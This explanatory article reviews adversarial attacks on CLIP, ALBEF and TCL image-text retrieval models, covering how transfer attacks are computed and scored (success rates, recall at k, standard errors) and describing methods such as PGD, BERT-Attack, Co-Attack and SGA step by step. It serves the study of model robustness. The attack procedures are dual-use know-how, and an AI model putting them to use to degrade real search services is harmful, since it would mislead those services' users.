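# Adversarial Attacks on CLIP-Style Image-Text Retrieval: How They Work, How Their Transfer Is Scored, and How They Compare

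## Image-text retrieval models and adversarial inputs

Image-text retrieval is the task of finding the captions that describe a given picture, or the pictures that fit a given caption. Current systems use neural networks to turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, then compare the lists. An adversarial attack on such a system makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the picture or the caption so that the right match drops down the ranking. Researchers have published these attacks steadily since 2022 and tested most of them on the same four models and two photo collections. They usually compute an attack on one model, try it on the others, and report how often it still works. To judge that number, readers need to know how the models rank matches, what the test collections contain, and how large a change the attacker may make.

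### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

The best-known retrieval model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (512 in the versions that most attack papers use). Both encoders place their embeddings in the same vector space, so a photograph can be compared directly with a sentence.

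The comparison uses cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

the dot product divided by the two lengths. Only the angle between the arrows counts. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

Before training, the arrows point in more or less arbitrary directions. Radford and colleagues fixed this with a contrastive objective. They took a batch of $N$ matching pairs (32,768 of them) and computed the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$ in the batch. Each image then has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss for image $i$ is

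$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. The fraction is near 1 when the right caption scores far above the rest, and the loss is then near zero. The same formula runs the other way, from each caption to all images, and training lowers the average of the two. Step by step this pulls matching arrows together and pushes the others apart.

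After training, the system answers a query by embedding it, computing its similarity to every item in the gallery (the collection being searched), and ranking the items from most to least similar. In text retrieval (TR), the query is an image and the gallery contains captions. Image retrieval (IR) reverses this, ranking images against a caption. The system can embed the gallery once and store the result, so a new query needs only one pass through an encoder and a set of dot products, which are fast to compute.

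Attack papers mostly test two versions of CLIP. CLIP-ViT uses a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a transformer that splits the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. CLIP-CNN uses a ResNet-101, an older convolutional design that slides small filters across the image. CLIP is a dual-encoder model, often called an "aligned" model in attack papers, because it compares the outputs of its image and text encoders only by similarity.

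### Models that re-rank the best candidates

A dual encoder compresses the whole image into one vector before comparing it with any caption. This is fast, but it loses detail. If a caption mentions a red coat and a blue bus, the image vector may not preserve which of the two was red.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, which adds a third network to deal with this. Its image encoder (again a ViT-B/16) and text encoder learn from a contrastive loss much like CLIP's, in a smaller space of 256 dimensions. A joint encoder then takes the outputs of both for one image and one caption, and lets the representation of each word draw on individual image patches. It outputs a matching score, the probability that the image and caption belong together. To train the joint encoder, Li and colleagues sampled a wrong caption from the batch for each image, with a higher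 probability for captions that resembled the image more.

The joint encoder must run separately for each image-text pair, so using it to search the whole gallery would be slow. ALBEF therefore ranks the gallery by cosine similarity first, then computes matching scores only to reorder the top candidates. With 1,000 images and 5,000 captions, scoring every pair would take 5 million runs of the joint encoder. Reordering the top 128 candidates for each query takes 768,000 runs for image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval combined.

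Re-ranking improves the results, though the first stage accounts for most of the accuracy. When Li and colleagues ranked by similarity alone on the Flickr30K test photos, ALBEF's average recall (a measure defined below) was 97.30% in text retrieval and 90.95% in image retrieval. Re-ranking a short list of 128 raised these to 98.57% and 93.99%, and changing the length of the list made little difference.

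The other common model with a joint encoder is TCL, introduced in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2022). TCL keeps ALBEF's three-encoder design and training data but changes the objectives. Besides pulling images towards their captions, it pulls together two altered copies of the same image (cropped or recoloured differently, for example), and does something similar for text. A further loss ties the embedding of the whole input to the embeddings of its parts, the patches of the image or the words of the caption. ALBEF and TCL are both fused models, and their close similarity may partly explain why an attack computed on one works on the other.

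An attack on a fused model can keep the right caption off the short list, or give it a poor matching score once it is on the list. A distorted image can cause either failure because the joint encoder uses the same image features as the first stage.

### Test photographs and recall at k

Nearly all the attack results come from two datasets, Flickr30K and MSCOCO. Flickr30K has 31,783 images with five captions each, and MSCOCO has 123,287 images with about five each. Researchers divide the images into training, validation and test sets using the standard Karpathy split, and attack only the test set. The test set has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions for Flickr30K, and 5,000 images and about 25,000 captions for MSCOCO.

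The usual measure of retrieval quality is recall at $k$ (R@k), the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the first $k$ results:

$$R@k=\frac{\text{number of queries with a correct item in the top } k}{\text{number of queries}}.$$

Papers report it for $k$ = 1, 5 and 10, and "average recall" is the mean of the three. This $k$ is unrelated to the length of ALBEF's short list.

Yang and colleagues put the three models side by side without fine-tuning them on the collection in question. Their R@1 figures, in per cent, are:

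| Model | Flickr30K, TR | Flickr30K, IR | MSCOCO, TR | MSCOCO, IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.0 | 68.7 | 58.4 | 37.8 |
| ALBEF | 90.5 | 76.8 | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| TCL | 93.0 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 53.5 |

The table is only a rough guide to the models under attack. CLIP's row is for its largest version, which is bigger than CLIP-ViT or CLIP-CNN. ALBEF and TCL were pre-trained on data that included MSCOCO training photos, and for the Flickr30K columns they were also fine-tuned on MSCOCO.

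In the table, text retrieval scores higher than image retrieval throughout, although a random guess would do equally well in both (5 correct captions out of 5,000, or 1 correct image out of 1,000). This is probably because an image query in text retrieval counts as correct if any of its five captions ranks first, so one precise caption is enough. In image retrieval, every caption is a separate query, including the vague ones. An attacker who wants to make an image query fail therefore has to push down all five captions, and much of the design of later attacks follows from this requirement.

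Second, MSCOCO is much harder. Its gallery is five times as large, so each correct answer has more close competitors. CLIP ranks the correct image first for only 37.8% of MSCOCO captions, but in the top ten for 72.2%. So many correct images rank just below first, and many of those ranked first probably lead by a thin margin.

### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The alteration must stay within a stated limit, called the perturbation budget. Without that limit, an attack would be pointless, because anyone can make a search fail by using a different photo.

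The usual budget for images is 2/255 per pixel value. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Neural networks scale these numbers to between 0 and 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. A budget of 2/255 lets each number move up or down by at most two steps, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122. A two-step change is less than 0.8% of the range and hard to notice by eye.

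The limit applies to each number separately, however, and the attacker may change all of them. CLIP takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose $g_i$ is the rate at which the similarity between the image and its caption changes as number $i$ changes. An attacker who moves every number by the full budget $\epsilon$, each in the harmful direction, lowers the similarity by roughly

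$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

Each term is tiny, but all 150,528 of them have the same sign, so they add up. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel. The contrastive loss doesn't prevent this, because it trains the model to rank the training pairs correctly but doesn't limit how much an embedding can change when the pixels change slightly.

For captions, the usual budget is one replaced word. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use both standard limits in *On Success and Simplicity*, and acknowledge that earlier work limited how many words an attack may replace but not what the replacements mean. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after its pixel values change by two steps in 255, but replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the caption's meaning while staying within the word budget. A model that then ranks the dog photo lower is arguably correct.

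Ren and colleagues also tried image budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Results at different budgets are not comparable, because a larger budget makes any attack easier.

### Attacking a model without access to it

The rates $g_i$ make up the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights of the model being attacked. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, call this setting unrealistic because a search service's operator has no reason to publish its internals.

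An attacker without the weights could send the service thousands of slightly different pictures and estimate the gradient from the answers, but that is slow and easy to spot. The attacker could instead download a public model, compute the attack on it, and hope the attack also works on the service's model. The downloaded model is the surrogate (many papers write "source model") and the model under attack is the target. The setting is black-box when the two models differ and the attack doesn't use the target's weights. Transferability is how well examples made on the surrogate work on other models. Transfer is plausible because all these models learn from photos with captions and have to pick up much the same regularities.

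The experiments only simulate a black-box setting. CLIP, ALBEF and TCL are all public, but the researchers don't use the target's weights when they compute the attack. ALBEF, TCL, CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN each serve as the surrogate in turn and are tested against all four models, which gives four white-box combinations and twelve black-box ones. ALBEF and TCL take images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Lu and colleagues resize the finished adversarial images when they move them between these models and CLIP. In those cases the target doesn't receive the exact pixels that the attacker computed.

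An attack can lose much of its effectiveness when transferred to a different model. Lu and colleagues used ALBEF to compute a simple attack that alters the image and the caption separately. The attack made ALBEF's top result wrong for 65.69% of the text-retrieval queries where it had been correct. On TCL, which has the same architecture and training data, the figure was 17.60%.

### A worked example

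A toy case with three photos and three captions shows how this happens. Let the embeddings have two dimensions instead of 512, so that an angle describes each one completely. The captions are "a dog runs on a beach" (at 20°), "a dog runs on grass" (50°) and "a red bus at a stop" (120°). The encoder places the three matching photos at 30°, 55° and 115°. Cosine similarity is then the cosine of the difference between two angles:

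| Photo | Beach caption | Grass caption | Bus caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photo | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.000 |
| Grass photo | 0.819 | 0.996 | 0.423 |
| Bus photo | −0.087 | 0.423 | 0.996 |
| Beach photo after the attack | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.139 |

In the first three rows, each photo scores highest with its own caption, so R@1 for text retrieval is 100%. Down the columns, each caption also scores highest with its own photo, so R@1 for image retrieval is also 100%.

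Now the attacker adjusts the pixels of the beach photo, within the budget, and rotates its embedding from 30° to 38°. The two dog captions lie at 20° and 50°, so the photo has just crossed the halfway point at 35°, and its top result is now the grass caption. R@1 in text retrieval falls to two out of three, although the photo's similarity to the right caption drops only from 0.985 to 0.951.

The damage depends on the metric. The beach caption still ranks second, so R@2 is unchanged. Image retrieval also still ranks the correct photo first for both captions. For the beach caption, the altered photo scores 0.951 and the grass photo 0.819. For the grass caption, the grass photo scores 0.996 and the altered photo 0.978.

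Finally, suppose a second model places the captions at the same angles but the original beach photo at 22°. The attacker fitted the pixel changes to the first model's gradient, and in the second model they turn the photo by only 5°, to 27°. The beach caption still scores higher, at 0.993 against 0.921, so the attack that succeeded in the white-box test fails in the black-box one.

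## How the attack success rate at top k is computed

The attack success rate (ASR) covers only the queries that the target model answered correctly before the attack, and gives the share of them that the model gets wrong afterwards. It excludes the other queries because those searches had already failed without the attack. As with recall, whether an answer counts as correct depends on the cut-off $k$.

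Let $C_k$ be the set of queries with a correct item in the top $k$ before the attack, and $A_k$ the set with one in the top $k$ after it. Then

$$\text{ASR at R@}k=\frac{|C_k\setminus A_k|}{|C_k|}.$$

The numerator is the number of queries in $C_k$ but not in $A_k$. In the example with three photos, the photo's own caption ranked first for all three before the attack and for two afterwards, so the ASR at R@1 is one third in text retrieval (TR). In image retrieval (IR) it is zero, and so is the ASR at R@2.

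### Checking the definition against published numbers

Ren and colleagues define the score this way, as the proportion of originally correct matches that drop out of the top $k$. Lu and colleagues, whose Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) is a common baseline, describe ASR less precisely, as the percentage of attacks that produce successful adversarial examples. This leaves open whether a query that failed before the attack counts as a success. The instructions in their code repository suggest that it doesn't, since each evaluation command takes a folder of "original rank" files as input, and the obvious use for those ranks is to pick out $C_k$.

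The published percentages also suggest that the success rate counts only queries the target model answers correctly without an attack. Flickr30K's test set has 1,000 image queries, so a rate over all of them would have at most one decimal place. In Ren and colleagues' run, SGA from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT scores 32.39% in text retrieval at R@1. No count out of 1,000 gives that figure, but 264 out of 815 does. Lu and colleagues report 8.96%, 29.33% and 31.17% for three simpler attacks between the same two models, which match 73, 239 and 254 out of 815. CLIP-ViT therefore apparently answers 815 of the 1,000 image queries correctly without an attack, and both groups score every attack on those 815. The same arithmetic gives 959 queries for ALBEF, 949 for TCL and 783 for CLIP-CNN, so the set of scored queries differs between target models.

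Attack papers often use the heading "TR R@1" for a column of attack success rates, which can be misleading because R@1 usually measures retrieval quality, where higher is better. In these columns, a higher number means the model did worse under attack.

### Why recall falls by less

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 queries correctly. After an attack, 560 of those 800 are still correct, and 20 queries that the model used to get wrong are now right. The ASR is 240/800, or 30%, while recall falls by only 22 points, from 80% to 58%.

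Part of the gap comes from the denominator. Recall divides by all 1,000 queries, which turns the 240 losses into 24 points. Recall also credits the 20 lucky gains, which takes off another two. If $R$ is the recall before the attack and $g$ is the share of all queries that turn from wrong to right, then

$$\text{fall in R@}k=R\cdot\text{ASR}-g.$$

The same ASR can therefore correspond to quite different drops in recall. On Flickr30K, an ASR of 50% would lower ALBEF's text retrieval recall by up to 48 points. On MSCOCO, it would lower the largest CLIP model's image retrieval recall by at most 19 points, because that recall starts at 37.8%.

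Because ASR leaves out the gains, it can be above zero when an attack does no net harm. For example, saving all the pictures at a slightly different quality could reshuffle some near-ties, making 20 queries fail and 20 others succeed. Recall wouldn't change, but the ASR would be 20/800, or 2.5%. Some of the lowest published transfer rates are about this size. In Lu and colleagues' results, projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that alters only the image, scores 3.06% from ALBEF to TCL in text retrieval, and 1.10% from CLIP-CNN to CLIP-ViT. To know how much of that the attack caused, one would need the ASR of random noise or plain resizing on the same photos.

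### Five captions against one image

In text retrieval, an attack succeeds at $k$ only if at least $k$ wrong captions score higher than all five correct ones. In image retrieval, at least $k$ wrong images must score higher than the single correct image.

An image's five captions can end up at very different ranks after an attack. Lu and colleagues measured these ranks on ALBEF after a simple attack that alters images and captions separately. The best placed caption, which determines whether the attack counts as a success, typically fell to around rank 600 out of 5,000, and the worst placed to around 2,200.

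This is the main reason TR rates are usually lower than IR rates. SGA from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT scores 32.39% in text retrieval and 44.07% in image retrieval. If the five captions failed independently, each with a 44% chance, all five would fail only 1.6% of the time. The actual TR rate is much higher because the captions tend to fail together, since one distorted image can move away from all of them at once. This comparison is rough because the IR rate covers only captions that ranked their photo first before the attack.

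When attack success rates are near 100%, the text retrieval (TR) rate can exceed the image retrieval (IR) rate. Ren and colleagues measured rates of 99.36% for TR and 98.42% for IR when they ran SGA against CLIP-CNN with CLIP-CNN itself as the surrogate. For black-box attacks of moderate strength, though, the scoring rule alone would produce a higher IR rate, so a higher IR rate is not evidence that a model handles captions worse than pictures.

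### The choice of k

Attacks succeed less often at larger $k$. SGA's success rate falls from 32.39% at R@1 to 8.64% at R@10 in text retrieval, and from 44.07% to 21.00% in image retrieval. The text retrieval rates are 264 of 815 queries and 85 of 984. The denominator grows because, before the attack, more queries have a correct caption in the top ten than in first place, but that alone would only have lowered the rate to 26.8%. The rest of the drop comes from the smaller numerator. An attack succeeds at R@1 if a wrong caption ranks first, but at R@10 all of the top ten must be wrong, and many correct captions fall only a few places.

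The formula doesn't require the rate to shrink as k grows. An attack that left every first-placed match in place but pushed others from ninth place to twelfth would score zero at R@1 and more than zero at R@10. The published attacks don't behave like this, presumably because they act most strongly on matches that the surrogate ranks near the top.

The supplement to *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), which introduces an attack called SADCA, argues that R@1 alone is too weak a test. The right item may merely have slipped to second or third place, which has little effect on the system as a whole. The supplement therefore gives R@5 and R@10 as well. These are its text-retrieval rates from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K, in per cent:

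| Attack | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.69 | 19.83 | 12.40 |
| SADCA | 81.10 | 62.10 | 55.08 |

SADCA succeeds on about twice as many queries as SGA at R@1 and more than four times as many at R@10. R@1 alone doesn't show how much further down the ranking SADCA pushes the correct captions.

The argument works well for a person who scans a page of results. It works less well for a program that uses only the top result, such as one that automatically attaches the best-matching caption to each photo. R@1 is the right measure for that program because it never uses a correct caption ranked second or lower.

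R@10 also depends heavily on the size of the gallery. Ten images are 1% of the Flickr30K test gallery, but in a collection of a million photos, dropping the right photo by 1% of the ranking would put it behind 10,000 others. In text retrieval, SGA from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT scores 31.41% at R@10 on MSCOCO, which has five times as many items, against 8.64% on Flickr30K. The photos and captions differ too, so gallery size may not explain the whole difference, but low R@10 rates on Flickr30K are weak evidence that a large search engine would be safe.

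### Which items the attacker changes

In the standard test, the attacker can do much more than submit a doctored photo as a query.

Lu and colleagues' results show that attacks change gallery items as well as queries. BERT-Attack replaces words in captions and leaves images alone. In text retrieval the query is an image, so BERT-Attack can break a query only by changing the captions in the gallery. It breaks 29.33% of CLIP-ViT's text-retrieval queries when ALBEF is the surrogate. Similarly, PGD alters only images, yet it breaks 13.21% of image-retrieval queries, where the query is a caption. Attacks such as SGA alter both images and captions, so the model compares an altered query with an altered gallery.

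In 2020, Zhou, Niu and colleagues distinguished query attacks from candidate attacks on image search. A query attack alters what the user submits, and a candidate attack alters an item that the system ranks. Their example of a candidate attack is a seller who alters a product picture to raise its rank, or a competitor's picture to lower it. A two-sided attack needs access to both the query and the candidates. For text retrieval, the attacker would have to submit the photo and also edit captions in the service's collection.

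Lu and colleagues also ran SGA on one kind of item at a time, and describe this as the case where the attacker can reach only the query. That fits half of their results, namely altered images in text retrieval and altered captions in image retrieval. The other half shows what happens when only the gallery changes. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the R@1 rates on Flickr30K, in per cent, are:

| Target | TR, both sides | TR, query image only | TR, gallery captions only | IR, both sides | IR, query caption only | IR, gallery images only |
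|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 45.42 | 21.18 | 12.64 | 55.25 | 26.43 | 28.00 |
| CLIP-ViT | 33.38 | 10.92 | 27.24 | 44.16 | 36.82 | 16.72 |
| CLIP-CNN | 34.93 | 12.52 | 27.97 | 46.57 | 37.77 | 17.77 |

The columns needn't add up, because some queries fail under either change alone and others only under both.

When SGA transfers from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT in text retrieval, attacking only the image succeeds on 10.92% of queries at R@1, a third of the figure usually reported. At R@10 it succeeds on 1.52%, or 15 of 984 queries. Changing only one word in each gallery caption succeeds on 27.24% at R@1. Most of the measured success against CLIP therefore comes from the captions, and a one-word change can alter what a caption means. Against TCL, attacking only the image succeeds more often than attacking only the captions, as one might expect because TCL and ALBEF have the same architecture.

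Image-only attacks built on CLIP rarely transfer to the fused models. In text retrieval, where the image is the query, their success rates are 3.86% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF and 2.09% from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF. Harmless reordering of texts with nearly equal scores might account for a fair part of these rates.

In Lu and colleagues' results for an attacker who can reach only the query, SGA beats earlier methods at R@1 on image queries for every combination of surrogate and target. It doesn't always beat them on caption queries, although the paper says it does so consistently. When attacks transfer from TCL to ALBEF, an earlier method called Co-Attack has a success rate of 27.13% on caption queries, compared with 24.77% for SGA.

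### How precise the rates are

The 1,000 test photos stand in for all the photos an attacker might use, and a different 1,000 would give a somewhat different rate. If $p$ is the ASR and $n$ the number of queries in $C_k$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 33% on 800 queries, close to SGA's result on CLIP-ViT, the standard error is 1.7 points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 30% to 36%. The 8.64% rate at R@10 has a standard error of only 0.9 points, but that is about a tenth of the rate, so low rates are proportionally less certain. MSCOCO's larger test set reduces the standard error at R@1 to about one point.

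Ren and colleagues observe that their TR results vary more than their IR results, and attribute this to TR having fewer queries. That is fair, but image retrieval's advantage is smaller than it looks because its 5,000 queries come from 1,000 photos, and the five captions of each photo depend on the same altered image. For SGA's 44.07%, the formula gives an error of 0.9 points if every caption is an independent trial. If the attack always succeeded or failed on all of a photo's captions, the error could be as large as two points.

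The "±" figures in some tables measure how much the result varies when the same attack is repeated. Lu and colleagues repeated SGA and report 33.38 ± 0.35 for text retrieval on CLIP-ViT and 34.93 ± 0.99 on CLIP-CNN. The results vary because SGA adds random noise to copies of the image while it computes the attack. Every run uses the same 1,000 photos, so a small spread shows that the attack is repeatable on those photos, not that it would do as well on new ones. Ren and colleagues used a single random seed and report 32.39%, which is a point, or eight queries, below Lu and colleagues' average of 33.38%.

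Comparing two attacks is easier than pinning down either one, provided both face the same queries. Suppose attack X breaks 33% of 800 queries and attack Y breaks 36%. If the two results came from separate sets of photos, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, and a lead of 3 points could easily be luck. On the same photos, most queries either fail under both attacks or survive both, and these have no bearing on which attack is better. Only the disagreements matter. Say Y breaks 44 queries that X doesn't, and X breaks 20 that Y doesn't. With $b=44$ and $c=20$, the standard error of the difference is

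$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which is 1.0 point. Y's lead is now three standard errors, and luck is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation needs the outcome for every query, but the published tables give only the rates. Readers can compute only the unpaired standard error, which is too large to settle many of the close comparisons. In Ren and colleagues' tests from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, a later attack called DRA has a success rate of 36.69% in text retrieval, compared with 32.39% for SGA. The difference is 35 queries, or a bit less than two unpaired standard errors. DRA is probably better, but these numbers alone don't prove it. Ren and colleagues' own attack, SimVLA, scores 52.52%, and sampling error can't plausibly explain its 20-point lead over SGA.

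Ren and colleagues removed one of SGA's steps and tested the modified attack's transfer from ALBEF to TCL. Its success rate on text retrieval rose from 45.84% to 46.68% at R@1 but fell from 16.13% to 15.53% at R@10. The attack succeeded on eight more queries at R@1 and six fewer at R@10, and neither change is large enough to be convincing on its own.

### What an average over targets leaves out

Many comparisons boil down to one number, the black-box average, which is the mean ASR over all target models other than the surrogate. With the usual four models, that means three targets. Here are SGA's text-retrieval rates at R@1 on Flickr30K from Ren and colleagues, in per cent, with the averages worked out from them:

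| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | – | 45.84 | 32.39 | 35.12 | 37.8 |
| TCL | 48.91 | – | 32.76 | 37.42 | 39.7 |
| CLIP-ViT | 12.41 | 14.33 | – | 38.44 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-CNN | 11.37 | 14.33 | 31.53 | – | 19.1 |

With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, SGA's average success rate is 21.7%, but none of the three targets has a rate close to that. SGA succeeds on well over a third of the queries against the other CLIP model and about one in eight against the fused models. Every row averages results from one close relative of the surrogate and two more distant models, so an attack could raise its average considerably by improving only on the close relative. That would not make it better at fooling unfamiliar models, which matters most to someone attacking an unknown service.

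An average over target models can also hide differences between them. In the MSCOCO results of *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, with ALBEF as the source model, SADCA averages 94.96% on text retrieval, and its strongest rival, a boosted version of SA-AET, averages 94.03%. But the rival does better on TCL, with 99.66% to SADCA's 98.35%. SADCA's lead comes entirely from the two CLIP models, where there was still room to improve. Reported averages are also worth recomputing, since the same table swaps the two for plain SA-AET from ALBEF. It lists 85.92% for text retrieval and 83.34% for image retrieval, but the rates for the individual targets average 83.34% and 85.92%, respectively.

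Averaging over three target models doesn't make the result much more precise either, because all three are tested on the same photos. If the attack fails on a photo for one model, it may well fail on that photo for the others. The sampling errors are therefore partly correlated and don't fully cancel out.

Finally, the average depends on which target models are tested. Ren and colleagues also tried SGA on BLIP, another image-text model. With CLIP-CNN as the source model, the attack succeeded on 13.62% of the text-retrieval queries. If BLIP replaced CLIP-ViT among the three targets, the same attack's average from CLIP-CNN would drop from 19.1% to 13.1%.

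## Attacks guided by a single image-caption pair

SGA and the attacks that followed it build on two older methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) for images and BERT-Attack for text. Both were developed to attack classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. Retrieval has no such labels, so researchers first had to choose something other than classification error for an attack on CLIP or ALBEF to maximise.

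### PGD on images

The one-step attack from earlier is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel value by the whole budget at once, so it relies on the gradient staying roughly the same along the way. In a neural network, the gradient often changes. After a pixel value has moved two units, the harmful direction may have reversed.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

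$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The operator $\Pi$ clips any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

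Lu and colleagues take ten steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 2/255. The red value from earlier must stay between 118 and 122. Suppose random noise starts it at 119.3 and the sign is positive for the first six steps. After five steps it reaches 121.8. The sixth would take it to 122.3, so clipping holds it at 122. If the sign then turns negative, the next step lowers it to 121.5. Ten half-unit steps add up to five units, enough to cross the whole permitted range of four. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs the clipping because it starts from random noise and nothing else restricts the step size.

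For a classifier, $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives the right label less probability. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) instead uses the distance between the altered image's embedding and the original's. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. PGD then drives the embedding away from its starting point in whatever direction is easiest, without using a caption. This loss requires a random start because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient there is also zero and PGD would leave the image unchanged.

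PGD is hard to beat on the model that supplies the gradient. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several small test images, and the final losses were very close. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better solutions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. But PGD is much weaker against other models. In Lu and colleagues' tests, PGD computed on ALBEF broke 52.45% of ALBEF's text-retrieval queries, compared with the 3.06% on TCL mentioned earlier.

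### BERT-Attack on captions

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore searches through whole-word replacements suggested by BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in hidden words.

The search first looks for the word that matters most. It hides each word in turn behind a mask and records how far the classifier's score for the right label falls:

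$$I_i=o(S)-o(S_{\setminus i}),$$

where $o(S)$ is the score for the full sentence and $o(S_{\setminus i})$ the score with word $i$ hidden. Choosing the word this way makes a big difference. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the attack cut accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%. When it picked words at random, accuracy only fell to 20.2%.

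BERT then processes the whole sentence, with no words hidden, and lists the most likely replacements for every position in a single pass. Leaving the original word visible keeps the replacements closer to its meaning. If the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit as well as "cat". The attack tries the candidates one by one and keeps the most damaging. Li and colleagues' version continues to the next word until the classifier gives a wrong answer, but the retrieval attacks replace only one word and usually try ten candidates.

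Without a label there is no score $o$ to reduce. Zhang and colleagues instead pick the altered caption $t'$ whose embedding lies furthest from that of the original caption $t$:

$$t'=\arg\max_{t'}\left\|E_T(t')-E_T(t)\right\|,$$

where $E_T$ is the text encoder. If the same distance also ranks the words, a caption of twelve words takes twelve runs of the text encoder with one word masked, ten more with a candidate in place, one for the original caption and a single run of BERT.

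Under this rule, a replacement could move the caption far in the embedding space but leave it just as close to its photo. SGA instead compares each candidate with the image.

Using BERT to propose replacement words adds to the risk of changing the meaning, because BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but they acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words. On long film reviews, human judges labelled 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered versions correctly. On MNLI's much shorter sentences, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, although part of that drop may be because people wrote the sentence pairs with many shared words. Captions are also short, and a single replaced noun can be the only mention of what the photo shows.

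### When two changes cancel out

The obvious way to attack an image and its caption together is to run PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the caption separately, which Lu and colleagues call Sep-Attack. It usually works better than changing only one of the two, but the changes can also interfere with each other. Zhang and colleagues show an example from visual entailment, the task of deciding whether an image supports a sentence. Altering only the image changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the attack failed when they also altered the sentence independently.

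The earlier three-photo example shows how this can happen in CLIP. The attack left the beach photo at 38°, which is 18° from its own caption and 12° from the grass caption. Suppose BERT-Attack also moves the beach caption and happens to turn it in the same direction, to 28°. The photo is then 10° from its own caption and still 12° from the grass caption, so its own caption is again the closest. If the caption had turned the other way, to 12°, the photo would have been 26° from it.

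In a fused model the image and the caption produce one joint output, so the two changes push the same point. If each push has length 1 and the angle between them is $\beta$, the combined shift has length

$$2\cos(\beta/2).$$

At 60° the pushes add up to 1.73. At 120° they add up to 1, the same as either alone, and at wider angles the second change undoes part of the first. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles for independent attacks on a visual entailment dataset and found them spread over the whole range from 0° to 180°.

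### Co-Attack's loss

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Co-Attack, first changes the caption with BERT-Attack, then runs PGD on the image using the altered caption. They chose this order because pixels are easier to adjust gradually than words. Only the image adapts to the caption, since the caption is fixed before the image changes.

For CLIP, PGD maximises

$$L\left(E_I(v'),E_I(v)\right)+\alpha_2\,L\left(E_I(v'),E_T(t')\right),$$

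where $v$ is the original image, $v'$ the altered one and $E_I$ the image encoder. The first term is the loss from before, the distance from the image's original embedding. The second is the distance between the altered image and the altered caption, and it steers the image away from wherever the caption has gone.

For ALBEF and TCL, Co-Attack targets the output of the joint encoder. Let $m(v,t)$ be that output for an image and a caption. The loss is

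$$L\left(m(v',t'),m(v,t')\right)+\alpha_1\,L\left(m(v',t'),m(v,t)\right).$$

The first term uses the altered caption on both sides of the comparison, so it measures what the image change adds. The second term measures how far both changes together move the output from that of the clean pair, so it is smaller when the changes partly cancel each other. Zhang and colleagues weight the second term by 3 in both losses. In their tests, any weight from 1 to 5 gave similar results, while a weight of zero gave a weaker attack.

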